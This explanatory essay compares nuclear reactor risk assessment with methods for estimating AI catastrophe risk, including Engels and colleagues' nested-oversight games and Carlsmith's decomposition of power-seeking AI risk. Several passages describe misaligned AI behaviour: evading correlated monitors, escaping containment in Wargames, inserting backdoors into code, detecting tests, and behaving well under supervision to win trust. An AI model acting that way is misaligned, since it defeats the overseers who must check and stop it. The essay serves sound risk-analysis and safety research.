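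These comparisons had two weaknesses that readers could easily miss. First, they counted only people who died soon after the accident. A later table in the executive summary shows that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would also cause about 170 extra cancers a year, declining over a few decades, or thousands in total. Second, the summary stated that the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but experience could not confirm anything so precise. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 67 per reactor-year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time. The summary's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was 300 times lower, and that difference rested entirely on the trees and the numbers that analysts had put into them.

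### Why the regulator kept the method and dropped the total

In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and praised the study as a pioneering step, but found that some of its statistical techniques were wrong. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had handled common-cause failures poorly and might have missed some accident sequences, which would make the probabilities too low. But it had also adopted cautious regulatory assumptions and given no credit for operators who improvise in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant,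 which would make the probabilities too high.

Lewis and colleagues also thought that a complete set of event trees and fault trees was impossible in principle. At best, an analyst can show with reasonable assurance that the missing sequences contribute little to the risk. They were unconvinced by the study's dismissal of fires and earthquakes as minor contributors. They recommended that, where data were inadequate, analysts use the trees to map possible accidents without pressure to quantify what they could not.

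Lewis agreed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the study's findings might be right and that nobody could measure whether they were. The study's defenders were more confident that it overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* set Lewis's criticisms beside those of the electricity industry's research institute. It argued that the risk figure was most likely 12 times too high and at worst nearly 4 times too low, but it also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

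The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the review on 18 January and withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. Its 1975 press release had called the study an "objective and meaningful" estimate of the risk, but the commission now said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Staff could send out copies only with Lewis's report attached. The commission still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, provided the cases were similar enough that poor data would not make the comparison unreliable.

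This division makes sense because many errors cancel in a comparison. An analyst who makes every pump look twice as reliable as it is will get the total wrong, but may still correctly identify the worse of two pump layouts. The condition about similarity matters because, in the example above, ignoring common causes would make a third pump look far more valuable than it is. An engineer might then choose it over a backup of a different design, which a defect shared by the pumps could not disable.

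### Three Mile Island and the numerical goals

In a short Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, also called *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock writes that after this statement the method "was dead. For two months." In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the 1975 study had identified as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the commission's research and regulation neglected these findings. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important in licensing, regulation and the design of new reactors.

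The accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of dangers but not its total. At the rate the study gave, even 100 reactors would have had less than a 2% chance of a meltdown between the study's publication and the accident. A rate ten times higher would have made a meltdown in that period about nine times as likely. One partial meltdown is weak evidence, but it suggests the figure was too low, contrary to what the industry's side had argued.

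The accident also led the commission to adopt numerical targets. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, its advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a trial set in 1980, with a goal for each hazard and a higher level of risk that would be unacceptable. The goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The committee did not propose a much lower rate because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make it very hard to demonstrate with confidence.

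That number is still in use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) describes a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a subsidiary objective, along with another for how often large amounts of radioactivity escape early in an accident. Both support broader public health objectives. The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 would have met the core damage target, since it is half as high. But the commission's staff have not usually said how confident they must be that a plant meets the target, and a later commission decision stresses that safety goals are not limits. Nobody can verify that a single plant meets the target by waiting to see how often it melts down, because a plant that meets it will probably never melt down. Engineers can still use the number to decide which weaknesses deserve attention.

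Aviation uses a target that looks stricter: less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, an aircraft flying continuously for a year would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophic failure. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an AI catastrophe within a century is equivalent to about 1 in 950 per year if the risk is constant, roughly ten times the goal for damage to a single reactor core. The harm would be far greater, but the estimate is also far more uncertain because it is not derived from measured failures.

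### What a reactor has that AI lacks

An analyst who draws a fault tree for a reactor can consult records of how often each type of pump fails. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates. The safeguards around it are also hard to assess, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence on how well they work severely limited.

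A reactor also keeps roughly the same design for decades, whereas developers retrain AI systems, connect them to new tools and replace them within months. A failure rate measured this year may therefore not apply to next year's version. The list of ways a reactor can go wrong is long but manageable because a reactor does a few known things in one place, but a general-purpose AI system can act in settings its developers never considered.

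A capable AI system with the wrong aim might search for gaps in its safeguards, which reactor parts such as pumps don't do. This is probably the difference that matters most for loss of control. Suppose an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000. But if both overlook the same kind of action, and the system has learned which kind, it can get past both every time. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then be far too low, even though testers had measured each safeguard accurately.

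Proponents have answers to the first three problems. They replace missing failure data with expert judgement, as nuclear engineers do. Lewis and colleagues accepted this in principle, provided that analysts had enough technical expertise to make the probabilities credible. Because designs change, Wisakanto and colleagues propose a new assessment after each major update or newly discovered exploit. And since even reactor analysts can never list every accident, they suggest sampling hazards systematically. These answers are reasonable but limited. Reactor analysts could at least try to show that the accident sequences they had left out were minor, and it is much less clear how anyone would do that for AI.

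### A report card for AI systems

In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors start with test results, expert judgement, and a description of the system and its safeguards. The tests include red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Assessors then work through a taxonomy of what the system can do, what it knows, what it can reach (such as the internet), and which parts of society it could harm. For each entry, they ask what would become possible if that feature were as strong as it could plausibly be, with everything else unchanged. They consider harm from competence as well as from error, since a system that skilfully does something dangerous may be worse than one that fails.

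Assessors next trace pathways between the system and the harm, working forwards from the system as in an event tree or backwards from the harm as in a fault tree, and estimate the probability of each step. In an invented example, a system has a 50% chance of being able to plan a serious attack on a power grid. If it can, there is a 10% chance that someone uses it for this during the assessment period, and if they do, a 2% chance of severe harm. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm through this pathway. If red teamers got past the system's safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors could use that as partial evidence for one of the steps.

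Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from less than one in a trillion to nearly even odds, and one of six severity bands, the highest being global catastrophe. A standard table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, estimate again and keep the highest remaining estimate. The final report card gives risk levels for different features of the system and kinds of social harm, plus an overall maximum.

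That maximum differs from the total in a reactor study, which adds the sequences together. Suppose assessors find 50 independent pathways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same harm. The chance that at least one occurs is nearly 5%, but the maximum is still 1 in 1,000. The framework therefore tends to overstate the risk from each pathway, because it keeps the highest estimate, and to understate the total risk, because it does not add the pathways together. It would be hard to say which effect is larger, much as Lewis's group could not say whether the reactor figures were too high or too low.

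Wisakanto and colleagues do not present the result as a precise probability, and they warn that reducing a system's risk to one figure loses important information. They want broad coverage, even if each answer is only mediocre, and they concede that different assessors may reach different results. Their written record of assumptions may well be more useful than the scores, because a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole assessment. Readers of WASH-1400 often could not follow its calculations well enough to dispute individual steps.

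### From test scores to expected damage

Other researchers want to estimate the actual amount of harm, such as the yearly damage from AI-assisted cybercrime. They begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that test what a model can do. A high score isn't enough to establish the risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model, how often, and against what defences. A pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to estimate risk using results from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. An expert who learned that a model could solve one of the tasks might, for example, raise their estimate of the chance of successfully creating malware by 5%.

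*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this to whole scenarios. Analysts use past incidents to estimate how often criminals attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts then estimate how these values would change for models at five levels of capability, giving a range as well as a best guess. Anyone can then look up the estimated risk of a new model from its test scores, which partly solves the problem of changing designs. But the method takes a lot of work, since a scenario with 30 uncertain values would need 150 estimates from each expert, and the procedure has two rounds.

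The estimates are multiplied together, so modest increases in several of them can greatly increase expected damage. If AI doubled the number of attackers, doubled the number of attacks each one made and raised their success rate by half, expected damage would rise sixfold even if each successful attack did no more harm than before. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

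*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the state of this work. Wisakanto, Murray and others who build such models co-wrote the report, which makes its list of problems more persuasive. One problem is a new form of common-cause failure. Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose a new AI has a 50% chance of being able to manage each of three necessary steps. If the three are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of managing them all, but if one underlying ability decides all three, the chance is 50%. These links are hard to model because their number grows quickly. Five uncertain values have ten pairs that might be related, and ten values have 45.

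The inputs have problems too. Models may detect that they are being tested, or score so well that a benchmark no longer separates them. Few experts understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate experts, but nobody has shown that the models' answers are accurate in absolute terms. Relying on AI to estimate the danger of AI is also circular, which is a worse problem if the system providing the estimates has reasons to mislead.

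The workshop's participants also thought that many current methods give something closer to a lower bound on risk, since analysts can model only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe. Adding up the risks from modelled scenarios is also not enough to produce a p(doom), which is supposed to include catastrophes that no analyst has thought of.

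### Loss of control

For cybercrime, past attacks provide a baseline, and there is an established catalogue of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no comparable catalogue and no historical cases from which to build one.

Some researchers are trying to supply the missing pieces. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks the danger into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring, and assigns tests to 13 measurable aspects of these. The three components resemble the inputs to an AND gate, because a system with a bad motive is much less dangerous if it can't act on it. Multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake, however, if they rise together. Better planning, for instance, would probably make a system both more capable of harm and better at hiding it.

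*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts from the organisation around the AI, using the example of a coding agent working inside an AI company. It counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, people could lose control without any component breaking, because the agent worked faster than its reviewers. The paper applies three systems-safety methods and finds hazardous scenarios that current frameworks do not address. Work like this could add missing branches to an event tree, but someone would still have to estimate their probabilities.

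### Checking a model before the accident

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. AI risk models have no such records because the catastrophes they describe have not happened, and the aim is to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest testing the models piece by piece. Researchers can run a randomised trial in which novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI system, then compare the measured benefit with experts' earlier estimate for that step. This would give one number in the model an empirical basis, like the failure rate of a pump in a reactor model, but it would not validate the whole model.

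Workshop participants also thought that an organisation that provides services to AI developers should not later audit them. The history of WASH-1400 supports their caution, since much of the study's trouble came from an agency that wanted it to reassure the public. Wellock thinks the method became more useful once nobody was relying on it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

In the meantime, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but show that the same precaution would reduce it most, which could be enough for a decision. The commission still allowed its staff to do something close to this in 1979. The method works only if the models really are different. If they all treat the steps of an attack as independent, that shared error may lead to the same wrong precaution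 in every model, just as several analysts who ignored common causes would all recommend the third pump.

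## How is the "Compton constant" calculated, and does it support a 90% risk?

There are no past cases of humans losing control of a superintelligence to count, but researchers can set one AI system to supervise another and record how often the supervisor fails. Engels and colleagues did this at MIT in 2025, and proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. That May, The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, one of the four, had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Some failure rates in the paper are also close to 90%, but they don't directly estimate that threat. They come from simplified games between language models, and using them to estimate the risk from a real superintelligence requires several large assumptions.

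### One system supervising another

People would find it very hard to check the work of a system much more capable than they are. Scalable oversight methods try to address this by having a weaker, trusted system supervise a stronger, untrusted one. Engels and colleagues treat supervision as a contest between a supervisor (the "Guard") and an adversary (the "Houdini").

Each side has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the supervisor's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the supervisor's chance of winning is

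p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the supervisor has a 50% chance of success. That falls to 24% if the adversary is 200 points ahead, and to 9%, or odds of ten to one against, at 400 points. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A supervisor would therefore need a lead of about 1,600 points to reduce its failure rate to 1 in 10,000, which American regulators use as a yearly target for reactor core damage.

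For each game, Engels and colleagues had many models play each other as both supervisor and adversary, then fitted ratings to the results, giving each model a separate rating for each role. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Arena rating is a rough measure of intelligence, since people may vote for the answer they like rather than the more capable model.

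Engels and colleagues then plotted the game ratings against the general ratings to predict contests between models that nobody has tested. They expected each plot to be flat where models are too weak to play at all, rise in a straight line, then flatten again where play can't get any better. (Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, will always draw.) They found this shape in a simple counting game. In the oversight games, they used a statistical test to decide whether to include the flat stretches or fit only a straight line.

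### A chain of supervisors

If the gap between the trusted system and the target is too wide, developers might bridge it with intermediate systems. The trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the second system becomes trusted and supervises a third, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every link has to hold, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product

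P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p comes from the Elo formula.

Suppose a target system has a general rating 400 points above the trusted one, and each extra point of general rating adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that the game gives the supervisor a 400-point advantage when the two models are equally capable. If the trusted system supervises the target directly, these two differences cancel and it has a 50% chance of success. If it instead supervises an intermediate system rated halfway between them, which then supervises the target, the supervisor has a 200-point advantage at each step and a 76% chance of success. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%, compared with 50% for direct supervision.

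When one point of general rating is worth one point in both roles, the calculation reduces to a single formula. With a general gap D, a built-in advantage A for the supervisor, and n equally spaced links,

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

The table applies it to a gap of 400 points.

| Links in the chain | Supervisor has a 400-point advantage | No built-in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
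| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Adding links makes the contest at each one easier but creates more chances to fail. In the middle column, two links work best. In the last column, every link is worse than a coin toss, so adding links only makes things worse, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is always best in that case. When the supervisor's advantage is very large, the best number of links approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is about nine for a gap of 1,500 points.

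### Results from four games

The four games are Debate, in which a judge hears two sides of a question; Mafia, a party game of hidden identities; Backdoor Code, in which one model inspects code that another has altered; and Wargames, a role-played story about containing an AI. The success rates below are for a general gap of 400 points, and each failure rate is 100% minus the success rate. The success rates also appear in the abstract of the version that Engels and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

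| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate does best partly because more capable judges were better at finding the right answer, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, greater capability helps the adversary more than the supervisor. Even Debate's 51.7% would be a poor score for a single judgement, since a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time.

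Wargames has the lowest oversight success rate of the four games, even though supervisors improved with general ability and adversaries hardly did. This is because the adversaries started far ahead. Their lead depends on the rules and on a third model, which generates the narration and the final verdict on whether the AI has escaped. A different narrator might produce quite a different success rate, although Engels and colleagues tried some stricter rules and found that the results changed little.

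There is no obvious way to combine the four games' rates. Their failure rates average 79%, but that average would be meaningful only if real supervision were equally likely to resemble each game. The choice of gap matters at least as much. In a summary for an online forum, Engels and colleagues note that the chance of success quickly falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points. The same method can therefore give a failure rate of about 50% for Debate at a 400-point gap, or close to 100% for any of the games at 1,000 points. Nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligence from the best system that people could trust to supervise it.

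### Repeating the risk

Getting through one such test would not settle the matter if a new one followed. Engels and colleagues extend the calculation to a risk that recurs. If the chance of losing control is p in each period of length τ, the chance of still being in control at time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

Control then has a half-life, like a radioactive element. This is the time after which the chance of still having it has dropped to 50%:

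t½ = τ × ln(2) / (−ln(1 − p)).

The half-life is about 6.6 periods for p = 0.1 and 0.3 of a period for p = 0.9. If a period is one year, these are about six and a half years and under four months. The chance of still being in control after ten years would then be 35% for p = 0.1 and one in ten billion for p = 0.9. For the half-life to reach 100 periods, p would have to be about 0.7%, far below the failure rate in any of the four games.

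A period is hard to define. It might be the time between generations of superintelligent systems, or between serious escape attempts. If the risk comes all at once when a new system is switched on, a half-life of 0.3 periods just means that control will probably be lost at the first attempt.

Compounding also gives the wrong answer here, as it does for a p(doom), when the doubt is about the whole approach rather than about each period. If there is a 10% chance that supervision never works and a 90% chance that it always works, the chance of still being in control stays at 90%, so there is no half-life.

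### From a game score to a real probability

Engels and colleagues call their work a first step towards measuring how often nested oversight fails. They consider it most important to repeat the tests in more realistic settings, such as the procedures that companies use to train and contain models, and say that only then would the results serve as an estimate of the Compton constant. Their forum summary also lists the opinions of well-known figures, from the negligible risk that the AI researcher Yann LeCun sees to the 10–20% given by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. They present this disagreement as a reason to measure the risk, which suggests they don't think they have already measured it.

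Multiplying the probabilities treats the links as independent. A shared cause made the reactor's two backup pumps less safe than multiplication suggested, but it can make a chain of supervisors more likely to succeed, because every link in the chain has to work. If the same circumstances decided whether both links in the two-link example worked, the chain could succeed 76% of the time instead of 58%. But a link may seem to work when it doesn't. If a system has bad aims but behaves well under supervision, people will mistakenly promote it to supervisor, and every later link will depend on it.

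A game score can also overstate or understate the real danger. Researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and in Wargames the models only had to describe what they would do. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. One version of the paper calls it premature to draw a conclusion from the high escape rates in Wargames, the game with the 90.6% failure rate. The coding game is closer to real work, but the flaws in its code were often obvious to a human reader, and real software is far more complicated than the short programs in the test. The same version adds that a failure rate below 1% could be disastrous if the code mattered to national security.

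The calculation also relies on extending a straight line beyond the data. The tested models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a span of 274 points, so any result for a gap of 400 extends at least 126 points past what was tested. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest adversaries did not do much better than 50% against the weakest supervisors, yet the calculated failure rate at 400 points is 90%. Much of that increase must come from the part of the line beyond the data. If adversaries stop improving at the task soon after 1377, the line overstates their strength, and if supervisors stop improving first, it understates the danger. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025. Researchers could now improve on the original figures fairly cheaply by repeating the experiments with much stronger models and checking whether the lines stay straight.

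The calculation also uses one kind of oversight to represent all the others. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a different method, in which the user chooses an acceptable violation rate in advance. With a target of 10%, it recorded violation rates of 9.7% in one setting and 10.9% in another. These are not failure rates for controlling a superintelligence either, and the method's guarantee assumes that someone can see how much harm each step did. But they do show that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the oversight method.

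The games measure how often supervision fails against a system that is trying to defeat it. Calculating the risk of losing control also requires the probability that a real system tries, and the probability that no other safeguard stops it. If the first is 50% and the second is 80%, a 90% failure rate gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%. The risk would be 90% only if both probabilities were 100%. However, if the same 36% risk recurred independently over five periods, the total risk would be 89%.

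Current tests do little to separate these factors. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), most tests produce a single rate that mixes the AI's tendency to overstep its limits with the chance that its surroundings let it.

### Where the 90% comes from

The Guardian writes that Tegmark reached the 90% by calculations "akin to" those that Compton made before the Trinity test, but gives no further details of the method. There is no record of Compton's calculation either. The 90% resembles the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames, which could be a coincidence. If Tegmark did take the number from those games, he would have needed reasons to prefer them to Debate and to think that 400 points is the right gap.

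It isn't clear what the 90% is a probability of. The Guardian wrote that a highly advanced AI would "pose an existential threat", which could be true even if the catastrophe never happens. The Compton constant is the probability of losing control, which Tegmark has treated separately from extinction. Improve the News' *Claims from Max Tegmark* lists, under January 2021, a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct this century if it loses control of AI. If the 90% refers to loss of control, multiplying the two figures would give a 45% chance of extinction from a superintelligence. But the figures are four years apart, and Tegmark may never have held both at once.

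None of this makes 90% an unreasonable belief. Tegmark made a more general argument in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), saying that humans keep tigers in zoos because humans are smarter, and that smarter machines would by default end up in charge of us. Anyone who finds this convincing and thinks nobody has yet found a good way to prevent it might well arrive at 90% without running any oversight games. The figure would then be a subjective probability, and the oversight results would support it only modestly, by showing that some simple forms of supervision do badly when the capability gap is wide.

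### Tegmark's proposal and the response

Tegmark mainly asked companies to calculate the Compton constant themselves. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. He hoped that if several companies calculated it and agreed on the result, this would create the political will for international safety rules.

There is a good case for asking companies for a number, because they would also have to state what they mean by losing control and how they plan to prevent it, and outsiders could then argue with the details. But agreement between companies would be much weaker evidence if they had all used the same games and fitted the same straight lines to the results. Companies would also be choosing the tests for their own products, and one that chose Debate over Wargames could nearly halve its reported risk without changing its AI. The proposal would therefore need common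 rules about the outcome, the gap and the type of test, and probably someone other than the developer to run the tests.

The press mostly repeated the number. PC Gamer softened the claim slightly, to a 90% likelihood that highly advanced AI "could" threaten humanity. Improve the News' *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control* presented the argument that companies cannot understand the danger of their models without a percentage, but Tegmark co-founded that site, so it is hardly an independent endorsement. He discussed the Compton constant for about eight minutes in a long interview in June 2025, Epoch TV's *Max Tegmark*.

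Detailed criticism is harder to find. One reader of the forum summary asked whether debate is limited by how well a single model can resist deception. The question is fair because the chain depends on a first supervisor that people can trust, and the formula assumes they have one.

By October 2025 Tegmark was arguing for restrictions without relying on a number. He supported a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that it can be developed safely, and in the interview with The World he compared this to society's rejection of human cloning. He later defended a similar position against the policy analyst Dean Ball in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira. The motion required scientific consensus and strong public support, but set no maximum probability. This avoids having to calculate the Compton constant, but leaves open how small experts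 would have to consider the risk before calling the technology safe.

It is unclear whether any developer had published a Compton constant by late 2026. A figure based on supervision in actual use would have been difficult to produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight of this kind in production. It also finds that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that a powerful and possibly misaligned AI would be safe to deploy under the alternative approach, which relies on safeguards designed to hold even if the AI tries to defeat them. Developers could still run laboratory tests and publish the failure rates, but like the MIT group, they would then have to establish how closely a test resembles the system that people will actually have to control.

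## How do analysts build an estimate from a chain of steps?

Decomposition covers the whole path to a catastrophe, whereas an oversight game can measure at most one step. An analyst splits the catastrophe into steps, gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Reactor engineers do the same with an event tree, but they can count how often a valve sticks. In the best-known decomposition of AI risk, all the inputs are one person's judgements.

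### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He was concerned that a capable system with the wrong goal might try to take power from people and keep it, because power is useful for almost any goal.

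Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, carry them out, and understand what they could do with more power.

| Step, given all the steps above it | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
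| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5%. The third column also contains several forecasts that most people would care about even if they rejected the last line, such as a 14% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

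The two steps at 40% reduce the total most. On step 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On step 5, a trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control. People might well contain failures on that scale and then change the rules.

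Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. The total leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he revised. Raising step 3 to 60% and step 5 to 55% would bring the total above 10%, but so would many other combinations.

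### How far the total moves

Small changes to several steps can change the total a lot. If we keep step 6 fixed and lower each of the other five by 10 percentage points, the total falls to 1.8%. If we raise each of them by 10 points, it rises to 12%. With changes of 15 points, the total ranges from about 1% to 17%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps and got totals from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

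The estimate reaches these extremes only if every step moves in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out. But a person who is too hopeful about one step is probably too hopeful about others, and the reviewers of Carlsmith's report show some signs of this.

Twelve invited reviewers gave their own probabilities, though some did not use all six steps. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%. Half gave 2% or less and half gave 3.5% or more, so Carlsmith's estimate was near the middle. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, to estimate the same steps. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with Carlsmith's figures and those of three reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

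| Step | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
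| Stated total | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 65% | 1% |

At every step, Garfinkel's estimate is at or below Carlsmith's and Kokotajlo's is above it. Neither is very far from Carlsmith on most steps, but Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's totals differ by a factor of about 160. Thorstad's total is tiny mostly because of his low estimates for steps 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40% for both, it would be about 0.7%.

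The superforecasters are more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps but much more hopeful about the later ones. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance of getting past step 3, twice his figure. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith notes that their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, though they put the overall risk at 1%. He lowered his own estimate only somewhat, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him much. He also considers step 6 largely a question of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters. But that step explains little of the gap, because replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product to only 0.5%.

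### Four barriers to catastrophe

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead. They describe four barriers, any one of which would be enough to save humanity:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful
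- alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy us
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a reason

They find serious problems with each. Much money and talent is going into overcoming the technical obstacles. A lasting ban would need rivals to stop together. AI systems would compete with people for resources and might resist human attempts to control them. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly, because even a small yearly risk would build up over the few thousand years the paper considers.

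To get a p(doom), they multiply the chances that each barrier fails, given that the ones before it have failed. One of their cases is an "alignment fan" who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance of saving us, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chances of failure are therefore 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, and

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or about 22%. Someone who gives every barrier a 50% chance gets 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each one 10% gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each one 90% gets 0.01%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, although the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. For someone who puts every barrier between 5% and 25%, the result runs from 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

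Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the risk at 5% or less, alignment and oversight together would then need at least a 75% chance. They regard this as quite a strong commitment, but it may be weaker than it sounds, since two barriers with a 50% chance each already give 75%. Someone who gave them 60% each would put the total risk at 3.2%. The argument rules out a risk as low as one in ten thousand for anyone who takes the problems with the barriers seriously, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is 3% or 20%.

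These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070 and cover only systems that seek power. *AI Survival Stories* also counts cases in which terrorists use AI to destroy humanity, but it excludes a future in which AI governs and leaves people free in their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably count.

### Do long chains give the wrong answer?

Starting from survival changes the question people answer but not the arithmetic. In both models, catastrophe requires every item on a list, so each extra item lowers the final probability. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this makes such estimates unreliable. The wiki page *Multiple Stage Fallacy* sets out his argument using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50%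 chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

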